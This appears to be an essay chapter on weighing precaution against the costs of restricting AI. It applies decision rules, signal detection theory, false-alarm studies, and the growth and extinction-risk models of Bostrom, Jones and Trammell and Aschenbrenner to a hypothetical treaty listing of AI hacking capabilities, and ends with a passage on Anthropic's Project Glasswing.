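The last row is the paralysis objection again. As Sunstein put it, the strong principle forbids inaction, strict regulation "and everything in between".

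Maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices here, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base precaution on one of them. Steel notes in *The precaution controversy*, the opening chapter of his book, that different scholars have proposed each rule as the meaning of the precautionary principle. The principle cannot mean both if it is to guide policy. The maximin choice looks weaker in this example. It saves 3 in the worst case but gives up 7 if the capability is benign, which makes sense only to someone fairly sure that the capability is dangerous. The example also doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions for maximin, because even a full listing leaves a loss of 60.

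### Steel's proportionality

Steel turns the vague idea of proportionality into two requirements that an official could check. In his account, each version of the precautionary principle specifies how much evidence is enough, how bad the harm must be, and what to do about it. His consistency requirement is that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. His efficiency requirement is that officials should prefer the less burdensome of the precautions that pass this check.

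Suppose the conference adopts a rule that restricts any activity if there is some scientific evidence that it could cause a loss of 20 or more. The unlisted capability could cause a loss of 100, so the rule requires restricting it. The side effects of a full listing come to 10 and those of licences to 3, so both are consistent with the rule, and licences are the more efficient choice. If the threshold were 5, the rule would exclude a full listing but still allow licences. If it were 2, the rule would exclude both, and the paralysis would return.

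Steel answers that last case by using the weak principle as a test for choosing between versions of the precautionary principle. By that test, officials should avoid a version that leaves them stuck, and should also avoid comparing costs in a way that turns scientific uncertainty into an excuse for endless delay.

This answers the charge of incoherence, and unlike Wiener's method it does not require the conference to estimate *p*. But the conference still has to decide how much protection it wants. If it asked its experts for a measure that averts at least 45, licences would fail the test and a full listing would be chosen. If it asked for any reduction in attacks, however small, a warning notice might be the least burdensome measure that passed. A party that wanted a particular result could therefore argue for the trigger and the target that produce it, much as it could with the definition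 of a catastrophe. Steel's requirements rule out some bad decisions, especially precautions that cause the kind of damage they are supposed to prevent, but the parties still have to do a fair amount of the weighing when they write the rule.

### Listing as a choice between two errors

Some opponents of precaution in AI policy prefer an "innovation principle", which requires officials to fully assess how a new rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. A regulator can make two mistakes, restricting something harmless or permitting something harmful, and the weak forms together require it to weigh the harm each would do. The strong forms conflict because each treats some value as too important to trade for anything else.

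Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a warning sign must be before someone acts on it. The decision depends on a ratio:

*(1 − p) × extra loss from restricting something harmless ÷ p × extra loss from permitting something harmful*

For a full listing in the software example, restricting a benign capability does 10 units more harm than leaving it alone, and permitting a dangerous one does 100 − 60 = 40 units more harm than listing it. If the probability that the capability is dangerous is 20 per cent, the ratio is (0.8 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 40) = 1. At a ratio of 1, listing and not listing have the same expected harm.

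Kaivanto also considers the evidence that the regulator could still collect, which gives him three zones. In the red zone, the ratio is so low that hardly any test result could make permission the better choice, so the regulator should restrict at once. In the green zone, the ratio is so high that hardly any result could favour restriction, so the regulator should permit at once. In the amber zone between them, the right decision depends on what the evidence shows, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

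The width of the amber zone depends on how well tests distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. Suppose test scores for both kinds of system follow bell curves with the same spread, and dangerous systems score higher on average. The table applies Kaivanto's model to licences in the software example. The red and green zones begin where only about 4 results in 1,000 could reverse the decision, which is the tolerance Kaivanto uses in his diagrams.

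| Gap between average scores | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tests are useless) | *p* below 7.5% | None | *p* above 7.5% |
| Half a standard deviation | Below about 2% | About 2% to 26% | Above about 26% |
| One standard deviation | Below about 0.35% | About 0.35% to 65% | Above about 65% |

A regulator should decide sooner when the science is poor, because waiting has no option value if tests provide no useful information. It might as well act on the losses it already knows about, and even a tiny difference between the expected losses from the two errors is enough to decide the case. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why debates about AI polarise. People who have stopped trusting scientists treat the evidence as worthless, then demand either a ban or complete freedom depending on how they see the losses.

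The amber label could mislead a treaty conference, however. At a probability of 50 per cent and with the better tests, licences fall in the amber zone, yet the expected loss is 50 if the capability is left unlisted and 33 with licences. Only about 2 per cent of harmless systems would score low enough to change the decision. The conference should therefore license first and monitor afterwards. Waiting without restrictions makes sense only in the part of the amber zone below 7.5 per cent.

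Kaivanto also shows where countervailing risks belong. Harm from the restriction counts whether or not the capability is dangerous, so it raises the top of the ratio, lowers the bottom, and always weakens the case for immediate restriction. The harm need not be equal in both cases, and losing defensive tools probably hurts more when attackers are active. If the harm from a full listing were 14 instead of 10 in the dangerous case, the total loss there would be 64, one more than with licences. Licences would then be better than a full listing however likely the capability is to be dangerous. With figures this close, the conference needs good evidence about defenders at least as much as it needs a good estimate of *p*.

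### Foundation models and regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on real users for a limited time, usually about six months, while a regulator watches. The idea spread through finance, where the World Bank counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries in 2020. Britain's medicines regulator now runs one for AI medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to establish at least one for AI. In Kaivanto's terms, a sandbox keeps the trial so small that neither mistake can do much harm. The product stays in the amber zone while the regulator and the company learn about its harms and changes that might reduce them.

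Kaivanto doubts that this would work for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies adapt to many tasks. The regulator would have to name the possible harms before it could compare the two errors, but the uses of such a model are open-ended. Careless users may misuse it, and criminals may look for uses its developer never intended or take over careless users' accounts. People can also combine it with other tools, or run it on their own machines in another country. He concludes that a sandbox for foundation models would need a different justification from the one his theory provides.

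Such sandboxes could still work, because keeping a trial small limits the damage even when nobody can list the possible harms, provided the developer keeps the weights and can end the trial. But the same doubt applies to Wiener's method. If regulators cannot list the harms of permitting a foundation model, they can't weigh them against the harms of restricting it.

A schedule of capabilities avoids part of the problem because the harms of finding and exploiting software flaws are much easier to name than the harms of a model that can do almost anything. The problem comes back if the parties can enforce the listing only by restricting whole models. The experts would then have to quantify the effects of everything else those models do.

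### When nobody knows the probability

Kaivanto concedes that interest groups would dispute every number in his model. An obvious objection to weighing is that *p* is unknown for a new AI capability.

Break-even probabilities weaken the complaint, because the experts need to know only whether *p* is below 7.5 per cent, above 70 per cent or between the two. If the candidates for *p* were the 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent that Sunstein saw no basis for choosing between, licences would be the best choice for all of them. A committee that could say only that *p* lay between 1 and 90 per cent could not settle the choice this way, because that range includes both break-even points. It could instead use minimax regret, which also selects licences here.

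The losses are as uncertain as the probability, and changing them moves the break-even points. Suppose a dangerous capability would cause a loss of 1,000, and each kind of listing averts the same share of it for the same cost as before. Licences are then better than no listing when *p* is above 0.75 per cent, and a full listing is better than licences when *p* is above 7 per cent. A committee that put *p* at 10 per cent would recommend licences under the earlier figures and a full listing under these. The parties would do well to check whether they have the same size of attack in mind before they argue about *p*.

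Very large losses cause a different problem, because the result depends on small probabilities, on both sides, that nobody can estimate. If the possible loss is 100,000, even a minute probability of danger seems enough to justify a listing. But a restriction could also raise the chance of a loss that size, say by pushing the work into a secret project. An increase of one in a thousand would add an expected loss of 100, which is ten times the side effects assumed for a full listing in the example. Weighing works best for harms that are serious and somewhat familiar, as most cyberattacks are. For extinction, it mostly helps the parties identify what they disagree about.

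A total also doesn't show who bears each loss. Under a full listing, companies in the treaty countries might gain most of the 50 while hospitals outside the treaty bore most of the 10. Wiener includes fairness among the things officials must compare, along with timing, severity and the number of people affected, but no formula determines how much weight fairness gets.

### Side harms and side benefits

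In 2002, when this method was gaining ground in American courts and agencies, Rascoff and Revesz argued in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that analysts searched for harms a regulation might cause by accident but ignored the accidental benefits. Leaving out those benefits makes regulation look worse than it is. For example, a stricter American limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust cleaned the air, as intended, and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies to cut greenhouse gases can be expected to cut ordinary air pollution too.

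Rascoff and Revesz trace the habit to politics. Risk tradeoff analysis rose with the deregulation of the Reagan years and the Republican Congress elected in 1994, and it could be used in place of cost-benefit analysis where the law forbade the latter. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a workplace safety rule, arguing that its cost would make workers poorer and therefore less healthy. The office backed down after protests in the Senate, and congressional auditors later found that it had used the argument improperly to avoid a legal ban on weighing costs.

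Graham and Wiener mentioned side benefits in their book but expected them to be rarer than side harms. They argued that organised groups push risks onto people who have no voice in the decision, that nothing similar produces accidental benefits, and that officials would remove any benefit that earned them no political credit. Rascoff and Revesz reply that excluding people from the decision explains only some side harms. They argue that a group lobbying for a rule would rather have one with side benefits, since the beneficiaries make useful allies, and that officials often cannot remove a benefit and would gain little by trying.

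That reply is convincing but limited, because it relies on reasoning and examples, and neither pair of scholars counted how often each kind of side effect occurs. Wiener has since pointed out that the 1995 book told analysts to include benefits as well as harms. He is right about the method, but the complaint about how agencies and courts used it is still valid.

Overlooking one side benefit could change the decision on software flaws. Suppose a full listing led companies to rewrite old programs more carefully, because they could no longer rely on AI to find the flaws, and this prevented ordinary crashes worth 4. The net cost of a full listing would fall from 10 to 6. If licences brought no such benefit, the probability needed for a full listing to beat them would fall from 70 per cent to 30. Companies that oppose a listing have a strong reason to report its side harms, but nobody has much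 reason to look for side benefits. The treaty should therefore require its experts to look for both, perhaps as part of the review of social and economic effects that some treaties already require.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

The experts could base a starting estimate of *p* on past alarms about technology. A plausible but unproven danger deserves less weight if most of those alarms were false than if most were true.

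Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They found them by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and a handful of books supplied most of the list. A case counted as a false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory action, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was not there. Their table of cases divides like this:

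| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 |
| Risk-risk tradeoff | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, American warning labels on saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a blight that did less damage than feared. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

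Their figures do not quite show that. Four in 88 is not the error rate of precaution, because the sample consists of cases that critics had picked out, and a case with undecided evidence may yet turn out to be a false alarm. The critics' list should have been full of false alarms, so it is telling that so few were confirmed. But Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) objected that an earlier version of the study labelled risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. The loss of the six tradeoffs also matters here, because they are the cases in which a restriction might have caused harm of its own.

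Allan Mazur, a scholar at Syracuse University, got a very different result. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, collected earlier by Edward Lawless. He chose old cases so that later research would have had time to settle them. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13, or 42 per cent, false. Lawless had selected cases for public controversy, whether or not a government acted, so the list measures the reliability of alarms more than that of regulation. The two studies also differ on some cases. Mazur counts the 1959 scare over weedkiller on American cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner put it among the undecided.

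In the software example, Mazur's cases suggest a *p* of 58 per cent, which favours licences. Hansen and Tickner's 28 real risks and 4 false alarms give 88 per cent, which favours a full listing. If all 32 of their undecided cases also proved false, the figure would drop to 44 per cent, which favours licences again. All three figures are far above 7.5 per cent. This supports taking a plausible danger seriously, but only mildly, because most of the cases concern chemicals, food and medicines, and a warning can be valid even if the harm is smaller than people feared.

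Mazur also found that warnings proved true more often when they began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that came alone proved true more often than those that came amid other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. By these standards, most warnings about AI capabilities would be somewhat less credible, because they come amid many others.

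False alarms also do harm. Mazur counts wasted money, needless fear and regulators' loss of credibility, which makes the next danger harder to deal with. The swine flu programme of 1976 had all of these harms, and some deaths as well. After a new strain infected a dozen soldiers, President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. The disorder was several times more common among the vaccinated, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

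Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time, and they may be right. But one member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. A few members discussed this during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. The minutes record no real discussion of the suggestion in the meeting itself.

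## How much is lost when AI is held back

The software example used invented figures for the losses from restriction. Opponents of restriction think the real losses may exceed the harm from AI itself. Some of the losses fall on defenders who give up useful tools. Most are benefits that arrive late or never, as in Sunstein's drug lag case.

### Why restriction might be the larger risk

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has argued for more than a decade for "permissionless innovation", the idea that governments should let people try new technologies by default. His reason is that laws written to prevent the worst case also block the most beneficial outcomes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019 and wanted regulators to deal with problems as they appeared. The economist James Broughel stresses that losses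 from regulation compound, since growth lost this year lowers income in every later year. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year instead of 3 is about 18 per cent poorer after twenty years.

In early 2025, the writer James Pethokoukis concluded that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. He argues in *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, please!, that rich and technologically advanced countries can solve problems as they happen, so they do not need to foresee them.

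The case is stronger when it concerns deaths instead of income. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, makes the case this way in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence might cure most of what kills them and might also help prevent wars and pandemics. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

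### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, a launch increases life expectancy when:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

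This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it neither lengthened nor improved anyone's life, no risk would be acceptable.

The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but most restrictions delay a launch rather than prevent it. Bostrom therefore adds a second model, in which safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying. The table gives the best delay for several cases, calculated from his formula.

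| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is fast, a short wait is enough. If research is very slow, people die during the wait, which brings little benefit unless the starting risk is extreme.

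The model makes delay look worse than it is by simplifying a life expectancy of 40 years to a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. In fact, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The model therefore roughly triples the number of deaths during a short delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, another year of waiting is worthwhile in the model only if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points. At the actual death rate, a cut of about half a point would be enough, and the best delay in the case marked "8 months" would grow to several years.

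Leaving out future generations matters even more. On Bostrom's figures, about 22 per cent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay would not be worth it even if it eliminated a 20 per cent risk of extinction. If future people count equally and humanity could otherwise last a million years, ten years is one part in 100,000 of that future. The same delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 100,000. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best if future people count.

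He acknowledges this in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he told readers that deciding which timing is best overall would require taking other important factors into account. His assumption is also fairly realistic as a description of politics, since governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But extinction would prevent those people from ever existing, and anyone drafting a treaty to prevent extinction would need an argument for treating their absence as irrelevant.

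Other changes have smaller effects. If people care less about years far in the future, the best launch date usually moves later, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the best date moves earlier. Bostrom also thinks old, ill and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Healthy diplomats from rich countries might overlook these people's interests at a conference.

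His practical advice is milder than the 97 per cent figure suggests. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself. He would therefore move quickly to that point and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on the results, so developers should launch soon if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This approach is close to a provisional listing with required tests, provided the parties lift the listing when the results are good.

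Bostrom doubts that a pause would go so smoothly. It might come too early, making people refuse to pause again when it mattered, or it might push the work into military programmes. He thinks an international ban with effective inspections might avoid some of the dangers of a national one, but would be more likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. The enforcement system might also lead to a global dictatorship. He sees fewer dangers in a limited agreement, such as one between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

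Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The models do show that a restriction can lead to a very large number of deaths if AI would otherwise soon end most deaths from disease and ageing, and the restriction would delay that.

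### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published as a journal article, the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Jones's (2025) summary slides describe a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income is worth the same to a person however rich they already are, people should accept a 33 per cent risk. If the value of extra income falls off more steeply, the acceptable risk drops to 2 per cent or less. Jones explains that people who already live well gain less from buying more, such as a fourth flat-screen television, than from having more years to enjoy the life they have.

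A simplified calculation shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6, and being dead is worth 0. With logarithmic utility, a year at *m* times today's income is worth 6 + ln *m*, which grows without limit as *m* rises. With more steeply diminishing returns, it might be worth 7 − 1/*m*, which never reaches 7. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/*V*, where *V* is the value of a year with AI.

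| Income with AI | Acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk, steeper diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% |
| 50 times today's | 39% | 14% |
| 500 times today's | 51% | 14% |

In the right-hand column, even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above about 14 per cent. The calculation leaves out the growth that would happen without AI. Including it would lower the acceptable risk, because AI would then add less.

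Jones finds that if AI cut death rates in half, even people with steeply diminishing returns to consumption should accept an extinction risk of about 25 per cent, because each individual cares about the total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. Bostrom's result agrees, for the same main reason. Without large medical benefits, the economic case for accepting a risk of extinction is weak except for people whose returns to consumption barely diminish.

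These calculations treat the risk as something to either accept or reject. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for growth without AI and for progress on safety during a pause. In August 2025, he corrected a coding error in his original results on pauses and reported that some pause was best for certain settings.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are prepared to spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5 per cent of national income every year, depending on how well the spending works. In his full model, spending at least 1 per cent a year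 is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. The results for AI vary considerably with the assumptions. Klement reports in *Preventing the Terminator scenario* that Jones's figure is 5.9 per cent of output a year in a case where the measures are less effective, and 29.5 per cent in another where the lives of children and grandchildren count.

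A treaty conference could use the same valuation as a rough test. A listing that cut everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1,000 to each person, so it would pass if delayed medicines, lower incomes and other losses came to less than that per person. A narrow listing might well pass, but a halt to all advanced AI would need to remove much more risk because people would lose much more. But Jones is writing about money spent on safety, and a listing that slows AI without making it safer gives people nothing in return for their losses.

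### When faster growth lowers total risk

Bostrom and Jones both treat faster progress as something that requires accepting more risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that this tradeoff is often illusory, because if dangerous technologies already exist, standing still leaves people exposed to them indefinitely.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology in which the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a loss just as complete and permanent) is 0.2 per cent a year. The chance of surviving is about 90 per cent if it takes 50 years to reach a safer stage, and about 95 per cent if it takes 25. Getting through faster is safer, even if the danger rises for a while.

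Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the total as a sum over levels of technology instead of years:

*total risk = sum, over all levels, of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)*

Strictly, the chance of survival is *e* raised to minus this total. An acceleration reduces the years spent at each level, so it lowers the total whenever the total is finite. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain on the present path. A temporary acceleration cannot change that, but a permanent one sometimes can by making the total finite.

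This first model gives no reason to expect a safer stage, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one from economics. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they give up more income for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. Risk falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if extra income loses value more steeply than under logarithmic utility. This steeper decline, which makes Jones cautious about AI, makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner more hopeful about growth.

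In the simulation, the present extinction risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is worth having but small compared with many estimates of the risk from AI. If AI produced the ten-year jump, an added one-time extinction risk of about 1 per cent would cancel the gain.

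The result depends on danger coming from technologies that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk and contrast it with transition risk, which comes from developing something new. If every new invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, hurrying doesn't change the total risk, and stopping before the dangerous invention avoids it. Jones models AI this way. If making several inventions at once is more dangerous than making them one after another, hurrying can increase the total risk. Better safety policy can offset this, because one precaution may cover several experiments.

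AI probably involves both kinds of danger. Criminals could misuse an existing hacking system every year until defenders patch the flaws, so getting better software sooner would shorten the exposure. Losing control of the first superintelligence would be closer to a transition risk. Building that system sooner would not help unless doing so also brought better methods of control.

They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose safety measures improve on their own timetable, however fast the dangerous technology advances. If the technology grows slowly enough, total risk stays finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows too fast, the risks keep adding up and catastrophe becomes certain. Research on controlling AI may be partly like this, since some experiments and institutions take time no matter how rich a society is.

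In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner stated their conclusion more carefully, writing that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. This is a good argument against stopping technology altogether, but it does not show that the present pace of AI is below the safest rate.

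### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

All these models rely on guesses about a technology that nobody has fully built. The effects of an older precaution, Japan's nuclear shutdown, are easier to measure. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months and burned more imported fuel instead. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive.

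They could do this because the shutdown affected some regions far more than others. Nuclear plants had supplied 44 per cent of the electricity in Hokkaido, 28 per cent around Tokyo and none in Okinawa. Between January 2011 and December 2014, electricity prices rose by 33 per cent in Hokkaido, 38 per cent around Tokyo and 14 per cent in Okinawa. Regulators approved the increases based on the companies' costs, so changes in demand were unlikely to have caused them.

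Neidell and his co-authors used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. They found that a 10 per cent rise in electricity prices led households to use about 3 per cent less two months later, and to cut back more in winter. They also found that a day below freezing raised a city's death rate by about 0.7 per cent compared with a mild day, and that cold weather was more deadly when electricity was more expensive. The extra deaths came mainly from heart and circulatory disease, as one would expect from cold homes. Comparisons within each city helped to separate the effect of prices from differences in season, local economy and energy-saving habits.

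They estimated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014, or about 19 per cent of all deaths linked to freezing weather. The cities held 28 per cent of Japan's population. If people elsewhere responded to prices and cold in the same way, the national estimate is more than 4,500 deaths.

For comparison, one projection put eventual deaths from the accident's radiation at 130, and the evacuation had led to an estimated 1,232 more by March 2015. Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices killed more people than the accident. This is true if only radiation deaths are counted. If evacuation deaths are included, the conclusion depends on the national figure, because the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities are slightly fewer than the combined 1,362.

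A larger difficulty is that the study does not estimate the shutdown's benefit, which was to prevent a possible second accident and other harms from running the reactors. The study measures a countervailing risk, but it does not establish whether the shutdown was a mistake. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), presented the findings as evidence about precaution in general, but one shutdown cannot support a conclusion that broad.

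The estimate may also be too low, since it leaves out illness and death caused by smoke from the replacement fuel. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the government's campaigns to save electricity after the accident also increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

Sunstein expected coal pollution to be the substitute risk from giving up nuclear reactors. When Japan closed its reactors, people also died because heating cost more, a less obvious effect. A treaty's experts could miss an equally indirect effect of an AI listing, such as higher prices for hospital software. But the Japanese government might have prevented many of the deaths by paying for poorer households' heating while the reactors stayed closed. Some side effects justify adding help or an exemption to a restriction rather than abandoning it.

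The study also shows how much easier it is to measure the loss of something people already use. Neidell and his co-authors had prices and death records from before the shutdown. If a treaty listed an AI capability before anyone used it, there would be no such records, and nobody could count the patients it would have saved.

### All of AI or a few capabilities

Bostrom, Jones, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly write about the speed of AI or technology as a whole, but a treaty schedule might restrict only a few capabilities. A ban on systems that break into computers without direction would not obviously delay a cure for cancer, and researchers could still use AI to design drugs, read scans and plan trials.

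Two of these papers support this reply. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. They note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They would accept well-targeted measures that do little damage to general progress. In Bostrom's models, treatments for ageing that came from more limited AI would reduce the loss from waiting for superintelligence. He thinks a delay of 50 years might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent. A treaty that protected medical AI while restricting superintelligence could therefore reduce the loss that most worries Bostrom.

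The reply is incomplete, because even a small delay to a very large benefit can cause a large loss. Suppose that AI would end almost all deaths, and that a listing slowed medical research by 1 per cent for a year. Those deaths would then end about four days later, and roughly 600,000 more people would die. The figure depends on these assumptions, and Bostrom himself expects systems just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments need long trials. But because the possible loss is so large, supporters of a narrow listing have to show that it would stay narrow in practice.

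Restricting only the listed capabilities may be difficult if the parties enforce the listing by limiting computation, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because such a limit would also restrict a large model's medical uses.

A dispute in the United States shows how much depends on a ban's wording. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

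The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, people would lose products they rely on as well as possible future cures, and the losses would start immediately.

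The AI researcher Gary Marcus has long wanted a federal AI agency, and he accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. On Bostrom's figures, the difference between a pause and a ban is large, since a pause of a few years would lose only part of what a permanent ban would.

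The phrase "exceeds human cognitive ability" is ambiguous. If exceeding people at one task were enough, it would cover chess programs. Scher and colleagues restrict the term to AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which would leave out a system that could run a devastating cyberattack but was poor at some unrelated skill. The other half of the bill's definition might cover that system, but only if someone could establish, ideally without a live test, that it was capable of disempowering humanity.

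The sponsors have a reason to include precursors, because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late. A treaty may need to list capabilities before harm is proven for the same reason. But the earlier the precursor, the greater the number of harmless systems likely to share it. For example, the ability to write and run code could help someone attack a power grid, but it could also help a small hospital schedule its operating theatres. In Kaivanto's terms, a broader definition makes regulators less likely to permit something harmful and more likely to restrict something harmless.

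Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most uses of AI alone, but it would still need to define the term, because programmers already use AI to help write the software behind later models. Treaty drafters could check for this problem before they vote by applying a proposed definition to systems already on the market, listing every one it covers, and asking their users what they would do without them.

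## Whether restrictions weaken defenders more than attackers

A broad definition would also take AI systems away from the people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids from hackers, because defenders and criminals look for the same flaws. Critics of restriction argue that a listing would weaken those who obey it, since a hospital would give up the tool while a criminal would keep a copy or find another.

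### The race between attack and repair

A flaw is dangerous from the day attackers can exploit it until the day users install a fix. In a hypothetical example, a defender with the listed system needs six months to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to every user. Attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they have an equivalent system. The table shows how long users are exposed in this example.

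| Rule | Restriction would stop attackers | Restriction would delay them nine months | Restriction would not affect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Full listing | Never | From month 9, indefinitely | From the start, indefinitely |
| Licence for the defender | Never | Never | 6 months |

The critics are right about a full listing if attackers eventually get the system and defenders do not. A licence does at least as well as no restriction in every column, but a defender who cannot get one is no better off than under a full listing. A licence also achieves less when repairs are slow. If the repair took 18 months and the restriction delayed attackers by nine months, users would still be exposed for the other nine.

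The table exaggerates the harm of a full listing in one respect. It treats the flaw as impossible to find without the listed system, but defenders have other tools.

### What early access to Mythos achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to the licensing option. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

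Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model in an earlier version.

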